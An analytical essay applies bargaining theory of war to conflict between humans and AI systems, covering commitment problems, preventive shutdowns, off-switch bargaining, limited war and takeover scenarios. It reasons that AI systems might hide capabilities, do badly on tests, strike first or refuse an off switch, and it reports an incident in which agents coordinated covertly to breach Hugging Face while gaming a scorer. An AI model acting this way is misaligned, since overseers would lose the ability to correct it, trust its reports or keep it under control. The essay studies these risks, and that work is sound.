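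*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a more general version, and Goldstein's is much the same. Sides A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole pot with probability p, but the war destroys a share d of it. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war and will accept any deal that gives it more. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will accept any deal in which A's share is below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

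Suppose that A and B are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2). Each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. (Goldstein's preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), a misprint that would leave no room for a deal here.) The range is always as wide as d, because peace saves the share of the pot that war would destroy. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would move to between 0.72 and 0.92, which would be a poor deal for B but still better than war.

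In the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein apply to ownership, each side can only attack the other or leave it alone. Here the sides can also adjust the terms of peace to favor whoever is stronger, which makes war harder to explain.

Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the sides can divide what they are fighting over as finely as they like. Some disputes seem impossible to divide. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War, and a company either deletes an AI system or keeps it. Fearon replies that money, or a concession on something else, can usually compensate the side that gives way. Powell adds that the two sides could always draw lots, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction, though it would be difficult to make the loser accept the result.

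According to Fearon, deals between rational sides fail for two main reasons. Each side may know things the other does not and have reason to lie about them. Or both may see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called a commitment problem.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, while B thinks A's chance is 0.4. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, A expects 0.56 from fighting and B expects 0.48. Together they would need at least 1.04 from a pot of 1, so no deal can satisfy both. If war would destroy a share d of the pot, no deal is possible when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in this case. Disagreement doesn't prevent a deal if both sides are too pessimistic, because each will then settle for less.

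The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If war would destroy 30 per cent of the pot, their estimates of one side's chance of winning could differ by about 0.43, and A and B could make peace after all. If it would destroy more than half, a deal would exist even if both sides were certain of victory. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to lead to war when the sides expect little destruction.

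Goldstein gives several reasons why the outcome of a war between humans and AI would be unusually hard to predict. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. There has never been such a war, and it might be fought over access to information or control of the internet rather than land. Biological and chemical weapons may not harm machines. Even a system's developers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals, and it may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

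Goldstein recognises that these are reasons for uncertainty, but not necessarily for disagreement. If both sides thought they had an even chance of winning, they could split the pot equally. He therefore adds that AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people. People may also assume that AI will always be a docile servant, and so be certain that they would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, they would then concede at most a fifth to avoid it, which would not satisfy an AI system that rated its own chances above one in four. A government that was certain of winning might also see no reason to negotiate.

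His point that the two sides may analyse evidence differently is hard to reconcile with his assumption that both are rational. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two sides with the same information disagree, at least one is reasoning imperfectly. This is plausible, since people have often misjudged wars even against other people.

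### Why the two sides could not just compare notes

Two sides that each know something the other doesn't could in principle share it and agree on the odds of winning, but Fearon explains why they often can't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have lost much of its advantage.

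An AI system could face the same problem. If it had discovered a way to shut down a power grid, it could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which engineers would then repair. A government with a secret method of disabling the AI would have just as much reason to keep quiet.

War can happen even if neither side is overconfident. Suppose an AI system's chance of winning is either 0.2 or 0.6. The system knows which, but people consider the two equally likely. War would again destroy a fifth of the pot, so a weak system will accept 0.16, but a strong one will fight if offered less than 0.48. If people offer 0.48, they avoid war and keep 0.52. If they offer 0.16, they have an even chance of keeping 0.84 or ending up in a war worth 0.32 to them, which averages 0.58. They therefore do better on average with the low offer, despite the risk of war. A strong system couldn't solve this by announcing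 its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

A side that wants to be believed has to do something that a weaker side would not dare to do. States mobilise troops for this reason, but mobilising can bring war closer. In July 1914, a German minister dismissed the warnings he expected from Russia as "blustering". An AI system that people did not take seriously might similarly be tempted to black out a city as a demonstration. Goldstein expects bluffing to have an unusually large effect because people would be so unsure at first of what AI systems can do.

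Powell doubts that missing information can explain every war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet many such wars continue. In the 1930s, Britain became more inclined to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. In cases like these, the sides fight because one cannot rely on any deal that the other would accept.

### Why a declining side might attack

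Goldstein thinks humans would have this trouble with AI systems that were growing stronger. He uses "power shift" to mean a change in each side's chance of winning, and describes it with two rounds of bargaining. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose humans and AI systems have a pot worth 1 to divide in each of two rounds. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys 20 per cent of each pot. Humans have a 0.9 chance of winning now, but will have only a 0.1 chance in the second round. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If humans keep the peace, AI systems can offer them at most all of the first pot, which is worth 1. In the second round, AI systems can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so they will leave humans no more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, so they do better to attack in the first round.

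The war is still a waste for both sides. AI systems can expect only 0.16 from it, so they would rather promise humans the whole of the first pot and half of the second. That would be worth 1.5 to humans, more than they could expect from war. But once the AI systems became strong, they would do better to break the promise, and nobody could make them keep it.

Not every decline leads to war. If humans' chance falls from 0.7 to 0.2, fighting at once is worth 1.12, while peace can be worth up to 1.36. However, this depends on how long the future is:

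| Humans' chance of winning | Number of rounds | War at once | Peace at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.1 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 0.7, then 0.2 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 0.7, then 0.2 from the second round on | 3 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| 0.7, then 0.2 from the second round on | 4 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

With four rounds, one generous payment at the start can no longer make up for three rounds of weakness. Powell shows that when the future is very long and both sides are patient, the declining side will attack if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d). If d is 0.2, this threshold is 0.25, which is also the largest disagreement at which a deal is still possible.

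A preventive war is one that a declining power starts while it is still strong. Fearon stresses that the declining power does not have to expect an attack. It may simply fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, as humans in the example fear having to live on 0.28. He argues that the United States fought Iraq in 1991 to stop it from gaining great influence over oil prices, since Iraq was never going to invade America. Humans might likewise attack AI systems that had no intention of hurting anyone. Proving that they were peaceful would not help those systems, because people would still expect worse terms from them once they were stronger.

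Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Germany's fear of Russia's growing power before 1914. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power for three reasons. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power (scaling laws), some abilities appear suddenly when developers train a larger system (emergent capabilities), and AI systems could speed up progress further by improving themselves (recursive self-improvement). Sudden gains worry him most, because they leave the side losing power little time to find allies or reach a settlement.

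There are few historical cases to test this against. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts between states are exceedingly rare. Peace between states may therefore depend partly on change being slow, a protection that AI could remove.

Humans may be most tempted to attack before AI systems look very dangerous. While people can still switch most of them off easily, humans' chance of winning is high and d is low. If a war would destroy only 5 per cent of the pot, Powell's threshold falls to about 0.05, and even a small expected decline could justify acting. People might call this a safety shutdown rather than a war. AI systems that expected this would have reason to strike first or to hide how capable they were becoming.

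### Surprise attacks and the cost of keeping guard

Even if the balance of power is steady, a deal can fail because a surprise attack offers too great an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

Suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 0.65 chance of winning, and that war destroys a fifth of the resources at stake. Each side can then expect to gain 0.52 of the original resources from a surprise attack. No division gives both sides that much, so at least one side always has a reason to attack. If attacking first gave only a 0.6 chance of winning, each side could expect 0.48, and an even split would give both a reason to keep the peace.

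Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it mainly makes other problems worse by reducing the number of deals that both sides would keep. The effect could be large between humans and AI, since cyberattacks and sudden shutdowns work best without warning.

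Powell adds that a secure peace may cost more than a war. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose humans control 0.8 of the pot but spend 0.2 guarding against AI systems, leaving them 0.6. If they have a 0.8 chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the pot, they can expect 0.64 from fighting. Even effective safeguards can therefore become a reason for war if they are expensive enough.

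### Bargaining over self-improvement and the off switch

A concession can make one side stronger, as with the Golan Heights. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. A war followed that neither side seems to have wanted.

Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems would have the same difficulty over self-improvement. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to improve themselves, and people will want to stop them. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a small improvement would make the systems more powerful. Accepting an off switch would shift power the other way, leaving a system less able to make people keep whatever they promised in return.

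Suppose the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. The AI system can expect a share of 0.4 from fighting. If it accepts a switch that raises humans' chance of winning to 0.9, humans can afterwards insist on at least 0.72, which leaves the system at most 0.28 in each later round. Over a long future, it would do better to fight than to accept. If the switch covered only some of its computers and raised humans' chance to 0.6, the system could still get as much as 0.52, so a deal would be possible.

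A refusal need not lead to war, because people might decide to live without the switch. Alexander and Simon's guarantee that officials would restore a suspended system could also make the switch easier to accept, but the system would have to trust the officials to keep the guarantee once they controlled the switch.

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) gives a reason to be less pessimistic than Goldstein about compromise. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and each piece of land makes its owner stronger in the next round. They never fight as long as a small transfer of land only slightly changes each state's chance of winning a war. War becomes possible when a small transfer changes that chance abruptly, as when one state gains the far side of a mountain range. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of what the states are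 bargaining over, and only a large jump in the chance of winning makes war certain. If war destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 0.25.

People and AI systems might be able to negotiate an agreement that lets the systems improve themselves in small steps, with tests after each one. A switch that can stop every system at once would be much harder to agree on. Small steps are still risky because abilities sometimes appear suddenly, so a modest upgrade could change the odds in a war far more than either side expected.

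Peace in Fearon's model can also end badly for the weaker side. If gaining territory greatly improves a state's chances in war, the stronger state can take all or nearly all of the territory through a long series of small demands. The weaker state gives in each time because fighting would be worse. If territory has less effect on the chances of winning, the demands usually stop at a fairly balanced division. Humans could likewise lose control to AI systems by making one reasonable concession after another.

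### Better measurement as a remedy

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, war games, and more research into how AI systems work internally. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence more as humans do, so that both sides would make similar estimates.

A reliable test of strength would prevent the war in the earlier example of the low offer. People could offer 0.16 to a system they knew was weak and 0.48 to one they knew was strong, and either would accept. But the test would have to work on systems trying to defeat it. A weak system would gain 0.32 by passing for a strong one, so it would have reason to exaggerate its strength, while a strong system planning a surprise attack would want to do badly on the test.

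The AI side would also need to know how strong humans were. Governments would be reluctant to reveal their best defences to a possible enemy, just as Japan was in 1904. If humans had good information but an AI system did not, the system might still overestimate its chances and refuse a fair offer.

More seriously, better measurement of each side's strength could encourage a preventive war. Fearon points out that in such wars both sides agree about their relative strength, and that this agreement is partly why they fight. If a trustworthy forecast showed humans' chance of winning falling from 0.9 to 0.1 within two years, humans would have a stronger reason to attack now. Better measurement would therefore be safest when combined with limits on how fast AI systems gain power.

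### Slower growth as a remedy

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. In the four-round example, humans' chance of winning a war fell from 0.7 to 0.2 after the first round, and war was worth 2.24 to them while peace was worth at most 2.08. With slower AI growth, if their chance fell in equal steps and reached 0.2 only in the fourth round, peace could be worth as much as 2.88. AI systems would have longer to compensate people before the balance of power turned against humans.

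But slower growth only postpones the problem if the total decline is just as large. If humans' chance stayed at 0.2 after the fourth round, war would again be the better choice for them with ten or more rounds. Lasting peace would require AI systems to stop gaining on people at some point, or people to find ways to keep up.

AI systems might have their own reason to accept a limit on their power. Fearon observes that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack while it is still weak. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Similarly, an AI system might let people keep control of the factories that make its chips. The arrangement would have to be hard to reverse, because otherwise the system could go back on it later.

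The main weakness of a cap is that humans compete with each other. A country or company that secretly exceeded it could gain an advantage over its rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The same distrust would make it hard for governments to agree on a cap. They could count each other's large data centres, but a better training method can make a system more capable without new computers and is much easier to hide.

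Goldstein also recommends trade, which would not require anyone to measure or limit AI capabilities. War would destroy the gains from trade. If that added loss raised d from 0.2 to 0.3, peace could survive a disagreement or a power shift of about 0.43 instead of 0.25, for as long as people still had something to sell.

### When the sides are not united or rational

All these results assume that each side acts as a single rational party. Goldstein treats rationality as a worst case, since it means that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategy. But the assumption may make war look less likely than it is. A government moved by anger or pride might reject a deal that was plainly better than fighting. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent stood firm in a crisis. If leaders rarely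 correct such estimates, human overconfidence about AI could persist despite considerable contrary evidence.

The model cannot predict a particular war, even between rational parties. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a given dispute ends in war is like explaining why a tossed coin lands on heads. Goldstein's reasons can show that the risk of war between humans and AI is unusually high without showing that war is more likely than peace.

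On unity, Goldstein replies that a group of AI systems can count as one side, because the structure of the game matters more than who is playing it. AI systems might even be better than people at acting together. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers programs that can verify each other's commitments and have no private information, which it acknowledges are substantial simplifications. These conditions would remove both of Fearon's causes of war between the programs. If AI systems even roughly met these conditions with each other but not with people, they could form a united side while humans remained divided.

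Divisions among humans can cause a war that would make no sense for humanity as a whole. Powell shows how this can happen when a government expects a victory to keep it in office. Suppose that humans have a 0.8 chance of beating the AI systems in a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute. Humans can expect 0.64 of the original resources from fighting, while the AI systems would accept a deal that gave humans up to 0.84. The party in office gets 90 per cent of the country's share, and its opponents get 10 per cent. The ruling party has a 40 per cent chance of staying in office if it makes a deal, and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins.

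For the governing party, even the best deal is worth only 0.35, while war is worth 0.52, so it will choose war although the country would be better off with the deal. Neither better measurement nor a cap on AI growth would change its decision, because it already knows the odds and isn't afraid of decline. The opposition would gain from peace and could promise the governing party a generous share of the benefits, but it would have little reason to keep that promise once in office.

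## What form a war might take and what could limit it

The bargaining model has two sides, humans and AI systems, but a real war could divide people and machines differently. In some wars that AI might cause, humans would mostly fight each other. How far a war goes also depends on whether each side has someone with the power to stop it.

| Who fights | What might start it | Who could agree to stop |
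|---|---|---|
| A machine state and human states | A preventive attack or a dispute over a border | Both governments |
| AI systems and humans in one country | A revolt against ownership, or a campaign against AI systems | The government and the rebels' leaders, if they have any |
| Scattered AI systems and the authorities | Systems that escape or resist separately | Nobody on the AI side |
| Human states armed with AI | An ordinary dispute, or an automatic reply to an accident | Both governments, if they still control their weapons |
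| Companies and governments | A struggle over who controls AI | Executives and ministers |
| Supporters and opponents of building artificial minds | Fear that it will soon be too late to stop | The leaders of both movements, if their followers obey |

A war with a machine state would be the most familiar kind, because both governments could negotiate a ceasefire and order their forces to respect it. It could also be very destructive, since a state can usually gather more weapons than rebels can.

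### Civil war as a kind of ethnic conflict

If AI systems live in existing countries, a war between them and humans would be a civil war. Goldstein compares the two sides to ethnic groups in a country where one group holds most of the power. He points to the fear of losing status, and also to Stuart Kaufman's argument that ethnic conflict turns violent when a group fears for its existence.

Kaufman's condition could apply to both sides. Many people already fear that AI will cause human extinction, and an AI system that expects its owner to replace it has good reason to expect deletion. Politicians looking for a scapegoat could make these fears worse. Goldstein mentions the argument that Argentina's rulers went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract people from trouble at home.

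The analogy with ethnic war has limits. People are usually born into an ethnic group and have relatives in it, so an attack on a few members frightens and angers the rest. Two AI systems from rival companies have no such tie, and one might gain from the other's shutdown. A government cannot change a rebel's ethnicity, but it might retrain a captured AI system to fight for the government. Some ethnic wars end when a group gets self-government in the region where most of its members live, but AI systems in data centres all over a country have no such region. Some humans would probably side with the AI systems, especially those who owned or depended on them.

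Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, makes the broader objection that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot deal with artificial general intelligence, but he means systems that exceed human ability. Comparisons with human wars are more useful near the human level, where either side could lose.

Drawing on research by James Fearon and David Laitin, Goldstein argues that weak states are especially prone to civil war. This applies only partly to AI. A weak government would find it harder to locate rebel systems and shut them down, but weak states also tend to have few large data centres and unreliable electricity. Unlike human guerrillas, AI systems cannot live off the land, so they might do better to revolt in a rich country and use a weak one as a refuge.

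Goldstein suggests two ways to keep AI systems from taking over a weak state. The first is to let stronger states intervene in weaker ones more freely, which he bases on the sociologist Ann Hironaka's argument that the international order props up weak states and so prolongs civil wars. Freer intervention would be dangerous because a powerful country could use the threat of AI as an excuse for conquest. The second is for governments to promise in advance to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state. This is less drastic, but governments might hesitate to keep the promise while the revolt threatened only a distant country.

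### Scattered attacks and the problem of blame

AI systems could also fight a guerrilla campaign with little coordination. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND that tested how American officials might respond. About 50 people, a third of them current or former officials, played members of the National Security Council.

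In the first half of each exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate with anyone.

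The participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down computer networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so wrongly blaming China might start a war with the country whose cooperation they most needed.

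Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. But participants thought the government was poor at shutting down selected machines, and they doubted that it could shut machines down on a wide scale at all. Smith and colleagues wrote the attack into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence that such an attack is likely. They do show that a war against an enemy that makes no demands would be hard to limit, because a government cannot offer a compromise when it doesn't know what the other side wants or who could accept the offer.

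### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 makes it more plausible that scattered AI systems could act together. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports about 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents in the attack.

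The agents were trying to do well on their tests. Roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible, and the attack was part of their search for ways to make an automatic scorer accept false solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents delegated work to each other and sometimes put the group's success before their own. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" and, after some delay, tried an experiment that would make it fail individually. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved alone.

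This is strong evidence that AI agents can organise in large numbers without a government or anyone telling them to. Schelling's man with six bullets could not hold off a mob whose members were willing to be shot for the sake of the rest. But an agent may lose very little by failing a test if its run is about to end anyway. An AI system with savings and a long future might be less willing to sacrifice itself.

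The incident is much weaker evidence about war. The agents made no demands and used no violence, and they were trying to do well on tests that people had set them. They all came from one company, so their cooperation does not show that systems from rival companies would unite. They also relied on that company's computers, whereas an army of AI systems would have to keep running after its owners tried to switch it off.

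There is also some doubt about the evidence, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the enormous record. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is a reasonable warning about how quickly such incidents are becoming more serious, but a takeover would require agents with a goal that outlasted the test.

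### Wars that humans and companies start

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans into five categories. One covers unintended catastrophes. The other four cover intentional ones, divided by whether the intention to kill came from a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. Humans are therefore the aggressors in three of the five categories. A catastrophe counts as intentional even if the attackers meant to kill only some people and the killing spread.

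In the scenario about states, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries trade less and have less to lose by fighting each other. Governments then put fleets of drones on their borders with orders to attack if an enemy crosses certain lines. One violation triggers a response that crosses another line. Leaders who try to stop the exchange look weak, and it grows into a world war that kills almost everyone.

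Whether automatic retaliation escalates a war depends largely on the size of each reply. If every reply does one and a half times as much damage as the attack that set it off, the tenth does about 58 times as much damage as the original attack. If every reply does only four-fifths as much, the tenth does about a tenth as much, and the fighting dies down. The one real advantage of automatic retaliation is that the enemy will believe the threat, but an accident can set it off just as surely as an attack can.

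The story about companies begins with robotics firms whose machines can mine materials and build more machines without outside help. Governments feel threatened, and employees become more loyal to their firms than to their countries. One firm destroys foreign spy drones and then attacks the country that sent them, without permission. Its government sends in the police, the firm responds with a secret cyberattack, and the government uses the army. Firms elsewhere start fighting their own governments, until one firm releases a disease for which only its employees have a vaccine. It hopes to use the vaccine to bargain, but the negotiations fail and most people die.

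Much of this scenario depends on the firms' independence from suppliers. Until a company can make its own chips and electricity, a government can stop a revolt by cutting off its supply. Governments therefore have good reason to watch for companies that are close to self-sufficiency, and to settle who controls a company's robots before it becomes self-sufficient.

In the story about individuals, people who want humanity to die out rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed the flaws in their plan. In the story where AI systems are the aggressors, humans still fight each other. Two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and a large minority of people accept them as a government. A world war follows between those who accept the new rulers and those who don't. The AI side wins, and the systems later exterminate the surviving humans, including their former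 allies.

Critch and Tsimerman present these stories as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. Each has so many steps that it is unlikely to happen exactly as told. They are more useful as a reminder that a good treaty between humans and AI systems would leave several other wars possible.

### De Garis's Artilect War

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper summarising his 2005 book, the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts that humans will fight each other over whether to build artificial minds at all. De Garis spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains. He uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. Such machines would be far beyond the human level, but the war he predicts begins before they can take part in it.

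He expects humanity to divide into three camps:

- **Cosmists** want to build artilects and regard this as the next step in evolution, almost as a religion. They think that human curiosity, the profits of the AI industry and military rivalry between the United States and China will make it very hard to stop.
- **Terrans** want to prevent it, because artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. They think nobody could predict how such complex machines would behave, and that Cosmists have no right to risk everyone else's lives.
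- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some hope this will end the quarrel, but Terrans see an advanced cyborg as little different from an artilect.

As machines become more intelligent, the camps form political parties. Then people begin to assassinate the heads of AI companies and sabotage robot factories. The Terrans know they could not defeat artilects, so they decide to strike while they still can. They seize a world government and try to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have prepared for the attack. The resulting preventive war kills billions of people late in this century.

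De Garis estimates the death toll by extrapolating from past wars, from about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and between 50 and 100 million in the Second. At best, this suggests how deadly the next war on that scale might be, and it gives no reason to expect one. He also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, and he concludes that this even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he also says that most people, including himself, were torn, and such people may well accept a compromise, such as the upper limit on machine intelligence he mentions.

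His technical forecasts have been inaccurate. He expected computers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020, and he thought engineers would learn to build artilects by studying the brain in detail. Today's leading AI systems came instead from training large neural networks on ordinary chips. His political forecast can't be proved wrong before the end of the century, but the early stages he described somewhat resemble recent events.

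On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, whom prosecutors have charged with attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty. Police found a document on him that called for the killing of AI executives and investors (Thubron, *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*). He had also written about human extinction, the Terrans' main fear, according to *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (The Decoder, 2026). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack.

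Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre. Nobody died in either attack. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines this violence. It finds that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism but is still mostly peaceful, with no sign of a coordinated campaign, according to a summary in Exame (*O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?*, 2026).

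Threats are much more common than attacks. ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* describes a CNN investigation that found more than 100 police call-outs in a year over threats connected with data centres, including about 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks. Very few led to violence. Many opponents of data centres worry about water, pollution and electricity bills, and do not object to artificial minds themselves. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* adds that the issue cuts across party lines in this year's American elections. De Garis was right that AI would make some people angry enough to turn violent, but there are no organised camps that could fight a war.

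### Why even bitter enemies hold back

Many wars stay limited even though both sides could do much more damage. China and the United States, for example, fought each other in the Korean War without trying to conquer each other's territory. Goldstein contrasts a limited war, which a side may fight to get better terms in a later settlement, with a total war, in which each side tries to disable the other completely.

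He describes the choice as a stag hunt, the same kind of game that Salib and Goldstein use for trade. The figures are shares of what the two sides are fighting over:

| | AI systems show restraint | AI systems wage total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans show restraint** | Humans 0.4; AI 0.4 | Humans 0; AI 0.3 |
| **Humans wage total war** | Humans 0.3; AI 0 | Humans 0.1; AI 0.1 |

The right choice for each side again depends on what it expects the other to do.

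Suppose humans think the chance that AI systems will show restraint is *q*. Restraint is then worth 0.4*q* to humans, and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Restraint is worth more only if *q* is greater than 0.5. When *q* is 0.6, restraint is worth 0.24 and total war 0.22. When *q* is 0.4, restraint is worth 0.16 and total war 0.18. The same calculation applies to AI systems, so the war stays limited only if each side thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back.

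The threshold of one half depends on these figures. If a surprise escalation were worth 0.38 instead of 0.3, the threshold would rise to about 83 per cent. If better defences left a side caught off guard with 0.05 instead of nothing, the required chance would fall from one half to about 33 per cent. Backup power and secure communications could therefore help limit a war as well as help people survive it.

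Two enemies often cannot discuss limits openly, or would not believe each other if they did. Schelling argued that they can still find limits through focal points, conspicuous lines that each expects the other to respect. If people try to choose the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" is a clearer rule than "not too many bombs", which two enemies would probably interpret differently.

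### Which limits would be missing

A limit is easier to keep if each side can answer a violation in kind. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States should aim at an enemy's forces rather than its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. Goldstein thinks many of these limits would fail between humans and AI because the two sides are too different:

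| Limit | Why two human enemies might respect it | What is missing with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing civilians | Both have civilians to protect | Any general-purpose AI system might join the fighting |
| Sparing cities | Both have cities | AI systems may have none, and their data centres may be inside human ones |
| Keeping to a border | Both hold territory, and distance weakens an attacker | AI systems may hold no territory, and distance matters little on a network |
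| Avoiding certain weapons | Germs, gas and nuclear weapons threaten both | Germs and gas may not harm machines |
| Protecting prisoners | Each may hold some of the other's soldiers | An AI system with copies elsewhere may lose little when people capture one |

These differences also make it hard to judge what response to an attack would be proportionate. If an AI system shut down a hospital's computers, nobody would know what people could do to the system that was equally bad. A response that seemed moderate to people might look to the system like the start of total war. Speed adds to the danger, because a side can respond to the other's restraint only if it notices that restraint in time, and Goldstein, following Schelling, thinks faster decisions lead to more mistakes.

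Goldstein may exaggerate how little the two sides would have in common. He suggests that nuclear weapons may be no greater a threat to AI systems than other weapons, but a nuclear war would destroy the power stations and chip factories that the systems depend on. Humans and AI systems would both need electricity, so a rule against attacking power grids would protect both. But cutting off the electricity may be the best weapon people have against AI, and they might not want to give it up.

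### Whether people could create new limits

Schelling thought that people mostly recognise focal points rather than invent them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to design limits before a war between humans and AI. But governments have sometimes strengthened a limit on purpose. In 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War, they agreed on a treaty against using poison gas in war.

Goldstein mentions an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard put forward in 1955. Humans would publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a particular computer cluster. If AI systems destroyed the city, humans would destroy the cluster and then stop. Both sides would know in advance what counted as an equal reply, so one attack need not lead to total war.

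Price lists would work best if the computers were expensive to replace and the AI systems could not do without them. If the systems could copy themselves elsewhere before the attack, they would lose only equipment, and they might consider that an acceptable loss for destroying a city. They would also know from the list which clusters to evacuate. People would have to leave out clusters that served their own hospitals and banks or were in the middle of cities. They would also have to be sure who had attacked them before they retaliated, and the RAND exercises suggest that this could take longer than a war would allow.

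Goldstein also suggests separating civilian AI systems from military ones. People could then offer to spare the civilian systems if AI forces spared human civilians. But an operator might turn a civilian system into a military one by giving it new instructions, much faster than an army can train a recruit. Inspectors would have to check what the systems were doing, and it might help to keep civilian systems on separate computers with no connection to weapons. The offer would also work only if the military systems cared what happened to the civilian ones. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would protect them only as long as they helped it do that.

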